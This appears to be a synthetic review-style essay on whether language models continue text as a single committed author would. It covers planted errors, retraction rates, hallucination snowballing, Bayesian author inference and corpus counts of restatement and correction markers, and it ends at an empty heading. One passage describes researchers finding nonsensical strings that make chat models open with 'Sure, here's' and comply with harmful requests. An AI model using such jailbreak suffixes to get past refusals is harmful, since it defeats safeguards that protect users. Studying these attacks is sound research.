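# Language models as predictors of a single coherent author

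## The claim and what it assumes

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. According to one account, a model learns to continue a passage as though a single writer, committed to everything in it so far, were still writing. The proposed reason is that most documents in the training data had such a writer, and writers seldom take back what they have written. The account applies to any continuation, but its consequences are easiest to see when the passage contains a mistake.

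Suppose someone writing a short history of London dates the Great Fire to September 1660 instead of 1666. A text predictor might continue with a correction. It might add that Charles II, who had returned from exile that May, had been back for only a few months when the city burned. It might give the year as 1666 two paragraphs later, without comment. Or it might leave the date alone and get something else wrong, such as the street where the fire began. The single-author account favours the remark about Charles II, because someone who believed the fire happened in 1660 could well make it.

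### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far (the context). Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution (sampling), adds it to the context and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while a higher temperature setting makes the less probable ones more likely to be picked.

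The formula has no term for where a token came from. If two contexts match token for token, the model makes the same prediction whether it generated the last sentence or somebody typed it in. Researchers use this by inserting a false statement into the context and observing how the model continues.

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of documents. At each position, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) for a probability of one half and about 2.30 for one tenth, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards then turns it into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model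 works on a dialogue between a user and an assistant and fills in the assistant's turns. The label on each turn is its role. Some developers also train a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working, with checks and reversals, before it answers.

### The three premises

The account needs all of the following:

1. Most documents have one author.
2. Authors seldom retract a statement within the document that contains it.
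3. A model that lowers its loss on such documents will infer an author of this kind from the context, and will continue as that author would.

The claims about authorship and retraction are about text, so someone patient enough could check them by reading documents. That wouldn't settle the claim about inference, which is about models.

The assumption that each document has one author fits only some text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token corpus of web text into 24 formats. Personal blogs, news articles and essays fit the assumption well. Comment sections and question-and-answer forums do not, since several people write there and may correct one another. Product pages, tables and spam are also a poor fit, because it is hard to identify anyone whose beliefs they express. The scheme records a page's format but not how many people wrote it, so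 it cannot be used to check whether most documents have a single author.

Joint authorship need not undermine the assumption of a single author, because scientists who write a paper together normally agree on one version before they publish, and it reads as if one person wrote it. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, describes what literary theorists call the implied or virtual author, who is suggested by the style of a text and is distinct from both the real author and the narrator. A text predictor has only the text, so it could infer at most an implied author.

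The premise that authors rarely retract statements is stronger than the premise that individual documents are coherent. Andreas observes that a web corpus as a whole contradicts itself, while individual documents are "mostly, locally" coherent. But a coherent author can still retract a statement, for example by writing "I gave the year as 1660 above; it should be 1666", so the rarity of retractions needs separate evidence. Marks and colleagues remark that people on the internet do not often flip-flop spontaneously about simple facts, which seems right, but they offer no count. And edited, published text doesn't show most of the second thoughts its writers had.

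The account also needs a low rate of retraction *after an error*, which a low rate per page does not establish. Suppose one statement in a thousand is wrong and writers correct half of their wrong statements later in the same document. A reader would then meet only one retraction in every two thousand statements, but a predictor that detected an error should assign a probability of one half to a later correction.

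Andreas supports the premise about models with a good example of why inferring an author would help. The context is "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe rutabagas are sentient, and the training data will hardly ever contain this phrase. To make a plausible guess at what follows, a model needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would think. By Bayes' rule, each sentence changes how likely each possible writer is. The example supports inferring an author with stable beliefs, but it doesn't show that the author will stand by them when they are wrong, which depends on how real writers behave.

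Andreas claims only that current models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and of other people it mentions. He opens with a failure by a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by explaining that she always made it for the narrator as a child, which contradicts the sentence in a way a committed author would not.

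Newer models also contradict themselves. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered that this was incorrect, then said in the same reply that it was correct. Their best guess is that the model was trying to portray a consistent character but failed because it had conflicting expectations of how that character answers yes/no questions. They may be right, but if every inconsistency counts as a failed portrayal, nothing could count against the premise. The account therefore has to predict where models will be consistent and where they won't.

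The single-author account also applies more directly to base models than to assistants. A base model is trained only to lower its loss on documents, whereas post-training has other targets. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can already simulate and leaves the underlying prediction in place, though they are unsure how complete this view is. Applying the single-author account to a chat assistant depends on something like their view.

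### Author, speaker and role

An author is the person who wrote a document, treated here as a hidden cause that a predictor can infer from the text. A speaker is a voice inside the document. For example, a journalist might publish an interview in which a historian says the Great Fire broke out in 1660. The document has two speakers and one author. If the historian is still talking, the next line will probably build on 1660. If the interviewer speaks next, "Wasn't it 1666?" becomes quite likely, even though nobody has retracted anything. The journalist may have known the right year and kept the error because it was what the historian said.

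Marks and colleagues make a related point with a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. Perhaps the story's author knows better and wants the character to be wrong. Perhaps the author believes it too. The sentence is the same either way, but the rest of the story will differ: an author who knows better can let another character object, and an author who shares the mistake has no reason to. (They use the word "author" in another sense as well, comparing the model itself to an author and the assistant to one of its characters.)

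The format of a page does not determine who its author is. Wettig and colleagues classify newspaper interviews as transcripts, along with court hearings and podcasts. A journalist selects and arranges what the interviewee said, but a court stenographer only records what people say. A court transcript therefore has more than one author, such as a witness and a cross-examining lawyer, who may never agree.

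The user and assistant labels in a chat transcript mark roles, which are different from authors, even though the transcript looks like an interview between two people. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors under each label, including the answer 3 to 1 + 1. The model continues a turn that already contains the error when the label is assistant, but starts a new turn in reply when the label is user. Because the label and the position in the conversation change together, Tsui limits his claims to "conversational role rather than authorship".

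### Defending an error and expecting more of them

Commitment is a writer's tendency to stand by, build on or defend what they have already said. Reliability inference is a reader's conclusion, based on one error, that the writer will probably make others. Either could lead a model that has made one false statement to make another, and experiments often measure only one of them.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of commitment in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that 9,677 is not a prime number and supported this by stating that 13 × 745 = 9,677, though the product is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. They reason that once "No" is in the context, "coherence would require commitment to that choice".

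In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models from the Qwen3 family write long factual answers, checked the claims one by one, and compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often it followed a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. The larger model was more accurate in both situations, but the gap between them was wider. Its rate of unsupported claims after a supported one was 0.29, against 0.74 for the smallest model. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives roughly 0.50 after an unsupported claim for the larger model, against 0.80 for the smallest.

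This ratio is a problem here because it counts any further error, whatever it is about. A false factorisation in defence of a wrong answer would raise it, and so would an unrelated mistake about someone's birthplace. Hard topics would also raise it, because errors cluster there. To guard against this, Chakrabarti repeats the comparison on answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims. This helps, but some parts of an answer can still be harder than others.

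The history of London shows how to distinguish the two tendencies. Commitment to 1660 doesn't affect which street the author names as the place where the fire began, whereas reliability inference makes a wrong street more likely. The tendencies can also have opposite effects, since a careless author might easily write 1666 on the next page but a committed one will not.

### Rival explanations

A model could stick to an error without inferring any author. The simplest possibility is copying. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models tend to repeat syntactic structures from the context, and *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing errors to word sequences in the context that strengthen the association with a false answer. The model would then repeat 1660 just because it is already in the context. Post-training data could also be the cause. Tsui argues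 that human demonstrations and preferences favour error-free answers, which leaves assistants with few examples of a mistake followed by its correction. If so, the reluctance to correct errors should appear or grow during post-training. Or the model may have learned a habit tied to the assistant role, checking text under the user's label and continuing from text under its own.

Two papers from July 2026 look for the cause in the mechanics of generation. Chakrabarti proposes decoding risk, which is how much a model's disagreement with a stronger model varies across the tokens it might choose. Sampling fixes one of those tokens in the context, and everything generated afterwards depends on it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) examines how errors propagate through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. It starts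 from the claim that earlier work had not formally explained why generating a token should suppress the ability to detect an error in it. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and none rules out an inferred author.

### What the account has to answer

The first question to settle is how often a model retracts a planted error, and whether that matches how often writers retract their own. If the account is right, retractions should be rare in the style of a published history and more common in the style of text whose writers openly change their minds. A correction marker, a word such as "Wait" or "However" that often opens a correction, should then make a retraction much more likely.

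Hedges such as "I think" weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters such as "I'm certain" strengthen it. An author who thinks the fire broke out in 1660 can withdraw the date more easily than one who is certain of it, so a model should correct the hedged version more often. Reliability inference complicates this, because certainty about a wrong date also suggests a poor historian.

A speaker who makes a mistake should stay committed to it, but an interviewer should still be free to object. If the author shares the error, neither speaker is likely to notice it. To test this properly, researchers would have to change the speaker while keeping the words, the role label and the position in the conversation the same.

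## Theory: why a text predictor would infer a committed author

A text predictor never has to settle on one author. It can assign a probability to each of several kinds of author and average what they would write next. For text that comes from many people, an ideal predictor's output would match this formula:

P(next token | context) = Σ P(type | context) × P(next token | type, context)

The sum runs over types of author. P(type | context) is the probability of a type given the text so far, and P(next token | type, context) is the probability that an author of that type would write that token next. For the history of London that dates the Great Fire to 1660, the types might include a historian who has the year wrong, a novelist who changed it on purpose and a student typing from memory.

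The formula is a theorem of probability and holds however one divides authors into types. It doesn't imply commitment, which has to come from how each type of author behaves. If the historian and the student would both go on building on 1660, averaging over them will predict text that does the same. But if the training data were full of people who check their dates and apologise, the formula would predict an apology.

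A model doesn't need to calculate this sum explicitly, since training only pushes its output towards the right total. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, therefore distinguishes the distribution that a real model learns from the ideal average over everything the text leaves out, such as the writer's goals and the facts of the case.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas gives the author types more structure. He uses the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent's beliefs about the world and desires for its future lead to intentions, and intentions lead to actions. A text then arises in three steps:

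1. The population supplies a writer with beliefs B and desires D, with probability p(B, D).
2. The writer forms an intention I to communicate something, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The writer turns the intention into an utterance U, with probability p(U | I).

Multiplying these probabilities and adding up over all possible writers and intentions gives p(U), the overall distribution of text. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of this distribution. He admits that this is a simplification, because some text expresses no particular intention and some is written by computer programs.

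Separating an author's beliefs from their desires helps when a text contains an error. A sincere historian who believes the year was 1660 will draw consequences from it, such as the remark about Charles II. A hoaxer who knows the right year will also stand by 1660, but will probably avoid details that would expose the hoax.

These three steps don't allow the author's beliefs to change within a text, so taken literally they imply a retraction rate of zero. The full belief-desire-intention model lets new observations change an agent's beliefs, as when a writer looks up the date halfway through. Even then, the reader sees a retraction only if the writer leaves the wrong sentence in place and adds a correction. A writer who can edit the text will usually fix the sentence instead.

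### How a sampled text acquires an author

Andreas points out that a language model, unlike a human writer, "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs". With an empty context, the probability of each author type is its share of the training data. Each sampled token then makes some types more likely and others less. If sampling happens to produce the claim that rutabagas are sentient, almost every type becomes very unlikely, and the model continues as if a believer had been writing from the start.

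Two runs from the same prompt could therefore end up committed to different dates. Andreas argues that when the training authors disagreed about a proposition, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about it, because only the authors it simulates have beliefs. He illustrates this with a small model trained on an artificial encyclopedia, and also discusses an example with real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of new reviews. The model had inferred something about the reviewer that affected what it wrote, although a reviewer's attitude to a product is much simpler than a set of historical beliefs.

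Sometimes a few words are enough to establish the author. Researchers searched for strings that lead chat models to open their replies with a phrase like "Sure, here's", and found nonsensical ones that make the models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain that once a reply opens this way, the model infers that the assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

### A worked example

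This example uses invented numbers. It has two types of author, and every author writes the same number of statements. Writers of finished text edit their work before anyone sees it. Live writers put down their thoughts as they come, as people do in chat messages.

| | Finished text | Live writing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors | 95% | 5% |
| Share of statements that are wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Share of errors that the writer retracts | 0.1% | 30% |

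Suppose the text contains an error and the predictor can recognise it. Errors by writers of finished text make up 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of all statements, and errors by live writers make up 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4%. Live writers are therefore responsible for 0.4 out of every 2.3 errors, or about 17%, although they are only 5% of authors. The chance of a retraction is:

0.174 × 0.30 + 0.826 × 0.001 ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

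Almost all of this comes from live writers. If every retraction opens with "Wait", and nothing else does, seeing that word after the error raises the probability that the writer is live from about 17% to 98%. If the same writer makes another error later, the chance of a retraction will have risen to about 30%.

In expert prose, live writers might be only 1% of authors. They would then account for about 4% of errors, and the chance of a retraction would fall to about 1.3%. "Wait" would still raise the probability of a live writer to 92%, so a single word can be stronger evidence about the author than the genre is.

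The absence of a retraction is also evidence about the author. With live writers again making up 5% of authors, leaving an error uncorrected lowers the probability of a live writer from 17% to 13%. A second error then raises it to 37%, and the chance of a retraction rises to about 11%. That chance rises only because the authors who make the most errors in this example also retract the most. If they never retracted, more errors would make a retraction less likely.

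The example also produces reliability inference. The next statement has a 3.0% chance of being wrong after an error and a 2.3% chance after a correct statement, a ratio of about 1.3. This ratio is within the range Chakrabarti measured, although nobody in the example defends an error or builds on one.

### When a model's own words count as evidence

So far the predictor could recognise the error, but many statements are about things it has no other information on. Suppose a historian reports in a published book that a parish clerk recorded eleven chimney fires near Pudding Lane in the year before the Great Fire. A model that has never seen this claim should still use it, because the historian has presumably seen the records, so the number is probably right and later pages will probably rely on it. Training documents contain many unfamiliar but informative statements like this, and a model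 that uses them will predict the rest of each document better.

When a model generates text, it may invent the clerk and the eleven fires. Nobody has looked at any records, but the model continues as it would from a real history, and later pages may describe the clerk's petition for a new water pump. In the worked example, a statement that the predictor can't judge has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, which makes the chance of a retraction about 0.12%. The chance of a retraction would stay the same even if nine in ten of the model's inventions were false, because nothing in the context distinguishes an invention from a report.

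In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) work through a formal version of this problem, which they call self-delusion. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. Someone trains a predictor on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert was told. The predictor learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, which is correct as a description of the expert.

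Now suppose the predictor is used to choose a box. It picks one at random, conditions on that choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. The true probability is one half, because the random choice, unlike the expert's, did not depend on where the prize was.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own choices as interventions, using the do-operator from the mathematics of causation. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the model's choice, then P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), so choosing a box leaves the location as uncertain as before. What the model finds in the box is still evidence about the location.

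In the history of London, the hidden information is whatever the historian read about the clerk. A model that samples a sentence about the clerk and then conditions on it in the ordinary way makes the same mistake as the predictor with the boxes. The mistake disappears if the model has the hidden information, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. Self-delusion should therefore be worst on subjects where the model has little other information, and putting the parish records in its context should reduce it.

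### Expert authors and reasoning models

Post-training could make this worse. Developers want an assistant to give true answers rather than the answers an average person would give, so they train it on examples of good answers to many kinds of request. On the single-author account, the model would infer from this training that an expert wrote every reply. Experts have few errors to retract, and their unfamiliar claims are usually worth believing. A model that has made up the parish clerk would then continue as though an expert had vouched for him.

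Some evidence suggests that the implied author affects how accurate a model's answers are. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are false. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt included truthful answers to other questions and attributed them to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who examined the internal representations of chat models and found that the assistant's was close to those of helpful, professional types of people. Neither result is about retractions.

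It is also unclear which feature of an expert would discourage retractions. High-quality text may rarely contain corrections because its authors fixed their mistakes before publishing. The cause might instead be prestige, if writers whose competence is on display are less willing to admit mistakes. A famous scientist's private lab notebook would help separate these explanations, because its author has prestige but nobody has edited it. Quality seems the more likely cause, since ordinary editing is enough to explain why corrections are rare, although a prompt that emphasises the writer's standing might discourage retractions even more. The Professor Smith prompt can't settle this because it combines an academic title, a promise of careful thought and examples of true answers.

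Assistants could also become overconfident, whether or not they infer an expert author, because they see too few examples of admitted ignorance in training. To write "I don't know" in the right places, an annotator would need to know what the model doesn't know, which is harder to find out than the correct answer.

Reasoning models are an exception to the argument. In one sample of working from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a sentence breaks off just before stating the degree of a mathematical object, and the next line starts to compute it. A model imitating a confident textbook would have filled in a number. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests how training could produce this change. It measures a model's delusion by how far its predictions diverge from the actions of a policy that has information the model was trained without. Further training on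 the correct distribution removes the delusion, and the paper argues that this can take little training if the model has already learned the structure of the task from recorded data. For a reasoning model, an unfounded claim in the working tends to lead to a wrong answer and a lower reward, so training can teach it to check its own earlier text.

Conditioning on its own words can also help a model. Writing out a step of its working may bring in a fact that the model had learned but would otherwise not have used.

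### Real models are not ideal predictors

The main objection to the theory is that it describes an ideal Bayesian predictor, while real models contradict themselves and sometimes fail direct tests of Bayesian updating.

One such test relies on the martingale property. Sampling its own continuation gives an ideal predictor no new information about the world, so its estimates should stay the same on average. In the worked example, the probability of a live writer after the error is 17.4%. There is a 5.3% chance of a retraction, which would raise it to 98.4%, and a 94.7% chance of no retraction, which would lower it to 12.9%. The weighted average is again 17.4%, as the martingale property requires.

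In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models on data whose order carries no information. In one experiment, they gave each model the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and had it generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left that range more often. They did worse on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version about patients' symptoms that used words instead of numbers. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from examples in the context in a Bayesian way.

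These results rule out a strict version of the theory for those models, which are now several years old. They matter less for whether models infer an author, because the datasets are small and artificial, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, and because the order of sentences in a document matters. A retraction has to come after the error, for example, so a model can reasonably make different predictions for the third sentence and the thirtieth. A more direct test of the theory would be to check whether a model's estimate of the author drifts on average as it generates prose.

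One of their calculations is also useful for prose. If a model has probability p of going wrong at each step, the probability that it goes wrong at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, that probability is 63% over 100 steps. A model could therefore imitate a coherent author quite well from one sentence to the next and still contradict itself within a few pages.

Passing the martingale test would not rule out self-delusion. When the predictor in the box example picks at random, its probability that the prize is in box 1 goes from one half to either one or zero, equally often. The average is still one half, so the predictor passes the test even though it becomes certain every time without any evidence.

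*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same property to define belief entrenchment. A model's belief is entrenched if an observer can predict from its initial value which way it will move during reasoning. For example, a model that is usually 70% confident before it reasons and 80% confident afterwards, with no new evidence, would count as entrenched. Entrenchment is different from predicting a committed author, because a model can predict that a historian will keep writing 1660 without itself giving that date a higher probability.

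Even an ideal predictor can be overconfident. Corielli shows this with two possible sources of zeros and ones, one that strictly alternates and one that flips a fair coin. If the coin happens to alternate for a while, the predictor assigns some probability π to the alternating source and predicts another alternation with probability (1 + π)/2. When π is 80%, this is 90%, although the true probability is 50%. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because it provides no information about the source. An outside signal that points to the coin can make it the more likely source, but only if the signal's reliability is greater than π. With π at 80%, a signal that is right 75% of the time would still leave the alternating source more likely, at 57%. Overconfidence is therefore not evidence against the theory, and a weak hint that an author is wrong might not change the continuation much.

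Contradictions are a bigger problem. Andreas divides them into cases where a model infers the wrong state of mind and cases where it infers the right one but fails to use it. The distinction helps diagnose failures, but it is as hard to refute as the idea of a failed portrayal. Comparing contexts is a better test, because even an imperfect predictor should retract more in some than in others.

### Three predictions and what would refute them

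**Retractions should be rare unless the genre or a cue makes them likely.** A base model should retract a recognised error more often in a chat log than in a published history. Researchers would first need to check that the model gives the right answer when asked separately. The prediction fails if the retraction rate is the same in both genres, or if the model corrects errors in published prose far more often than human writers do. Adding a cue such as "Wait" is a weaker test. Tsui found that adding it after planted errors led to many more corrections, but any model that has learned which words tend to follow "Wait" would show this effect, whether or not it infers an author. A stronger test would be whether one retraction makes the model more likely to retract a later, unrelated error, as in the worked example.

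**A hedge should make a retraction more likely, but it may also suggest that the writer is ignorant.** An ignorant writer might be willing to withdraw the date without knowing the right one, and is more likely to get other facts wrong. These effects could cancel out, so researchers need to measure retractions of the hedged claim separately from errors on other subjects. If a hedge increases errors on other subjects but not retractions, the model is inferring that the writer is less reliable, but not that the writer is less committed to the claim. If neither rate changes, the prediction has failed altogether.

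Genre could produce a misleading result here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that live writers in the worked example hedge 40% of their errors and writers of finished text hedge 10%. A hedged error then has a 46% chance of coming from a live writer, and the chance of a retraction rises from 5.3% to about 14%. This happens even though each type of writer retracts hedged and unhedged errors equally often. A fair test would compare hedged and unhedged claims within the same genre.

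**The speaker who made a statement should be the one committed to it.** In the interview about the Great Fire, the interviewer should question the date 1660 more often than the historian does. The prediction fails if changing only the speaker doesn't change how often the date is questioned. Simply copying the date would produce that result, because the date is in the context whoever speaks next. The prediction could still hold if many interviewers didn't question the date, because some authors share the mistake.

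## Corpus counts: how often writers contradict, repeat or correct themselves

In the worked example, writers of finished text retract one error in a thousand and live writers retract three in ten. Those numbers are invented, and the account's predictions depend on the real ones. Researchers have counted how often writers restate themselves, how often they mention events that didn't happen, and how often words such as "Wait" appear in training data, but they have studied retractions much less.

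### A speaker who never wastes words

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers try to tell the truth and to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turn this idea into a formula. Their Gricean speaker has a fixed set of beliefs, w, and produces a text z with probability:

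p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I(z; w) − c(z))

Here c(z) is a penalty on the text, which could be its length, and α sets how much information matters relative to that penalty. I(z; w) is the information the text gives a listener about w. It equals the log probability the listener assigns to w after reading the text, minus the log probability before.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with someone who says "I have two cats". This person could well continue with "One is orange", but is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it.

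The formula gives the same result. Suppose the speaker has exactly two cats, and the listener initially considers zero, one, two and three cats equally likely. "I have two cats", read as "at least two", raises the listener's probability for two cats from one quarter to one half, so it conveys log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information. "I have a cat" then leaves the probability at one half, so it would take effort to say and convey nothing. "I don't have a cat" would lower the probability to zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never says it.

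A Gricean speaker can be wrong about the world, because w stands for the speaker's beliefs, not facts. But w stays the same throughout the text, as the author's beliefs do in Andreas's three steps. The formula therefore assumes a committed author, so it can't be evidence that real writers are like that.

### The entailment test

Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. In 2022 Merrill and colleagues proved that if Gricean speakers wrote a whole corpus, the exact probabilities of its texts would reveal which sentences entail which. The 2024 paper writes the test as:

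E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability of x followed by nothing, and p(xy) is the probability of x followed by y. Subtracting log p(x$) from log p(xy) shows how likely a writer is to continue from x to y rather than stop. Subtracting log p(y$) from log p(yy) makes the same comparison for a writer who has just written y and might repeat it. The score is the first difference minus the second, so the effort of writing y cancels out. Repeating a sentence conveys nothing new, so if y is as unlikely after x as it is after itself, x must already have conveyed y. A score near zero therefore indicates entailment, and a higher score means that y adds information.

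Even in theory, a score near zero doesn't always mean entailment. According to an erratum to the 2022 paper, rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also score near zero.

Nobody can run this test on natural text just by counting sentences. In 2022 Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing pairs of four-word sentences would require a corpus of about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Pairs of ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much. The 2024 paper therefore takes its probabilities from language models, using the smallest and largest public versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat. It applies the test to four collections of sentence pairs built by crowd workers (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI) and to artificial pairs that depend on a single feature, such as "and" and "or", "all" and "some",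 or numbers.

On the crowd workers' pairs, the test detected entailment better than chance, but only with its sign flipped. Entailed sentences scored higher than the others, although under the theory they should score lower. Models that were better at predicting web text also did better on the flipped test. The flip remained when Merrill and colleagues removed contradictory pairs and compared entailed sentences with neutral ones, so contradictions didn't cause it. The original sign worked better for "and" and "or", and mostly for numbers.

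The flip may occur because the models misjudge the probabilities. When Merrill and colleagues used labelled pairs to fit new weights for the four terms, the terms for a repeated y received smaller weights than in the theory. They suggest that transformers, the type of model involved, tend to copy from the context and so overestimate how likely a sentence is to appear twice. Copying is also a rival explanation for why a model sticks to an error. The flip may instead occur because real writers repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers do, which the researchers checked directly in text.

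### How often writers restate themselves

Merrill and colleagues looked for passages of six consecutive sentences in which the first five entail the sixth. They kept a passage only if two trained classifiers agreed on it, then removed the remaining mistakes by hand.

| Source | Sentences entailed by the five before them |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
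| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

These figures are probably too low, because both classifiers had to agree. On Yahoo! Answers, one classifier alone flagged 8.16% of sentences. The Multi-News figure may be a special case because that dataset is for summarising several articles at once. If some passages ran across two articles, the sixth sentence might repeat what a different writer said.

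A Gricean speaker would almost never write an entailed sentence. Merrill and colleagues conservatively assume that the speaker could have used a sentence of the same length to convey 10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An entailed sentence should then appear at most once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) sentences. The rates in the table are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

Of the entailed sentences inspected, 44% repeated something and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One Yelp reviewer complained about finding a lemon in a beer, then insisted that it was a lemon and not an orange. A Wikipedia article listed what the extinct animal Glaucosaurus was not, then concluded that it was probably an edaphosaur.

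Merrill and colleagues considered whether writers repeat themselves in case a reader missed something, but when they adapted the test to such writers, it still worked only with its sign flipped. They find another idea more promising, that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so stating the conclusion takes less effort. The remark about Charles II would be such a conclusion if the history had already given the date of his return.

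The count therefore supports part of the idea of commitment, namely that writers repeat and build on what they have said. It doesn't measure retraction. A sentence doesn't entail its own retraction, so the method groups retractions with ordinary sentences that add something new. The researchers also didn't check whether the earlier sentences were true, so the count can't show what writers do after a mistake. Someone could instead search the same passages for contradictions, but they would have to discard cases where a writer describes a popular belief in order to reject it, and they would miss corrections that come several pages later.

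### Events that did not happen

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. If they are right, a model can lower its loss by tracking whether a document is reliable. They also test this by training small models. Their hypothesis doesn't require writers to defend their errors.

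Their evidence from real text comes from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels 112,276 mentions of events as certainly happened, possibly happened, possibly did not happen, certainly did not happen, or unclear. Ravfogel and colleagues used the 71,274 mentions in the training portion with a "certain" label, of which 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, which means that if one mention is false, the chance that another from the same article is also false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%.

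Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions cluster in the same articles, but the labels don't identify false assertions. The annotators marked an event as certainly false when the text reports that it didn't happen. In one example from Li and colleagues, a driver brakes and reverses the engine but is "unable to stop in time", so "stop" counts as false even though the sentence is presumably true.

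The annotators judged each event from the text alone, so they would mark a mistake such as "the Great Fire broke out in September 1660" as something that certainly happened. The figure of 2.09% is therefore the rate of reported non-events and does not measure how often authors are wrong.

The clustering also has simpler explanations than careless authors. A single "not" can apply to several events, and an article about a cancelled expedition will mention many things that never took place. One of the annotation rules would also produce clusters by itself. If an event is labelled as certainly not having happened, its preconditions in the same article get that label too.

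The documents come from a collection that *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes as 4,480 Wikipedia documents, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. Many people may have edited each article, so even a real cluster of errors would not have shown that one careless author was responsible. The hypothesis may still be correct. To test it, researchers would need to check statements against outside sources and see whether errors cluster by author when topics are equally difficult.

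### Words that often open a correction

Tsui counted correction markers in eight post-training datasets. His markers include "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". In five datasets of ordinary answers, the median example contains no markers, and even the 99th percentile is only two. The medians are much higher in two datasets of working written by reasoning models, at 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3. The remaining dataset, s1K-1.1, comes from research on making models reason for longer, but its median is also zero.

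The markers are only a rough guide to retractions. "However" usually introduces a contrast, so a median of 170 markers doesn't mean 170 retractions. A plain correction such as "I gave the year as 1660 above; it should be 1666" contains none of the words listed. Long examples also have more room for markers, so a rate per thousand words would allow a fairer comparison.

A median of zero is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the writers never correct their errors or that the answers contain hardly any errors to correct. Either reading fits Tsui's view that assistants learn their reluctance to correct errors from post-training data, but an assistant could learn that reluctance even if the base model had none. The pattern would support the single-author account only if it also appeared in the documents used to train base models.

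### Backtracking and contradiction in web text

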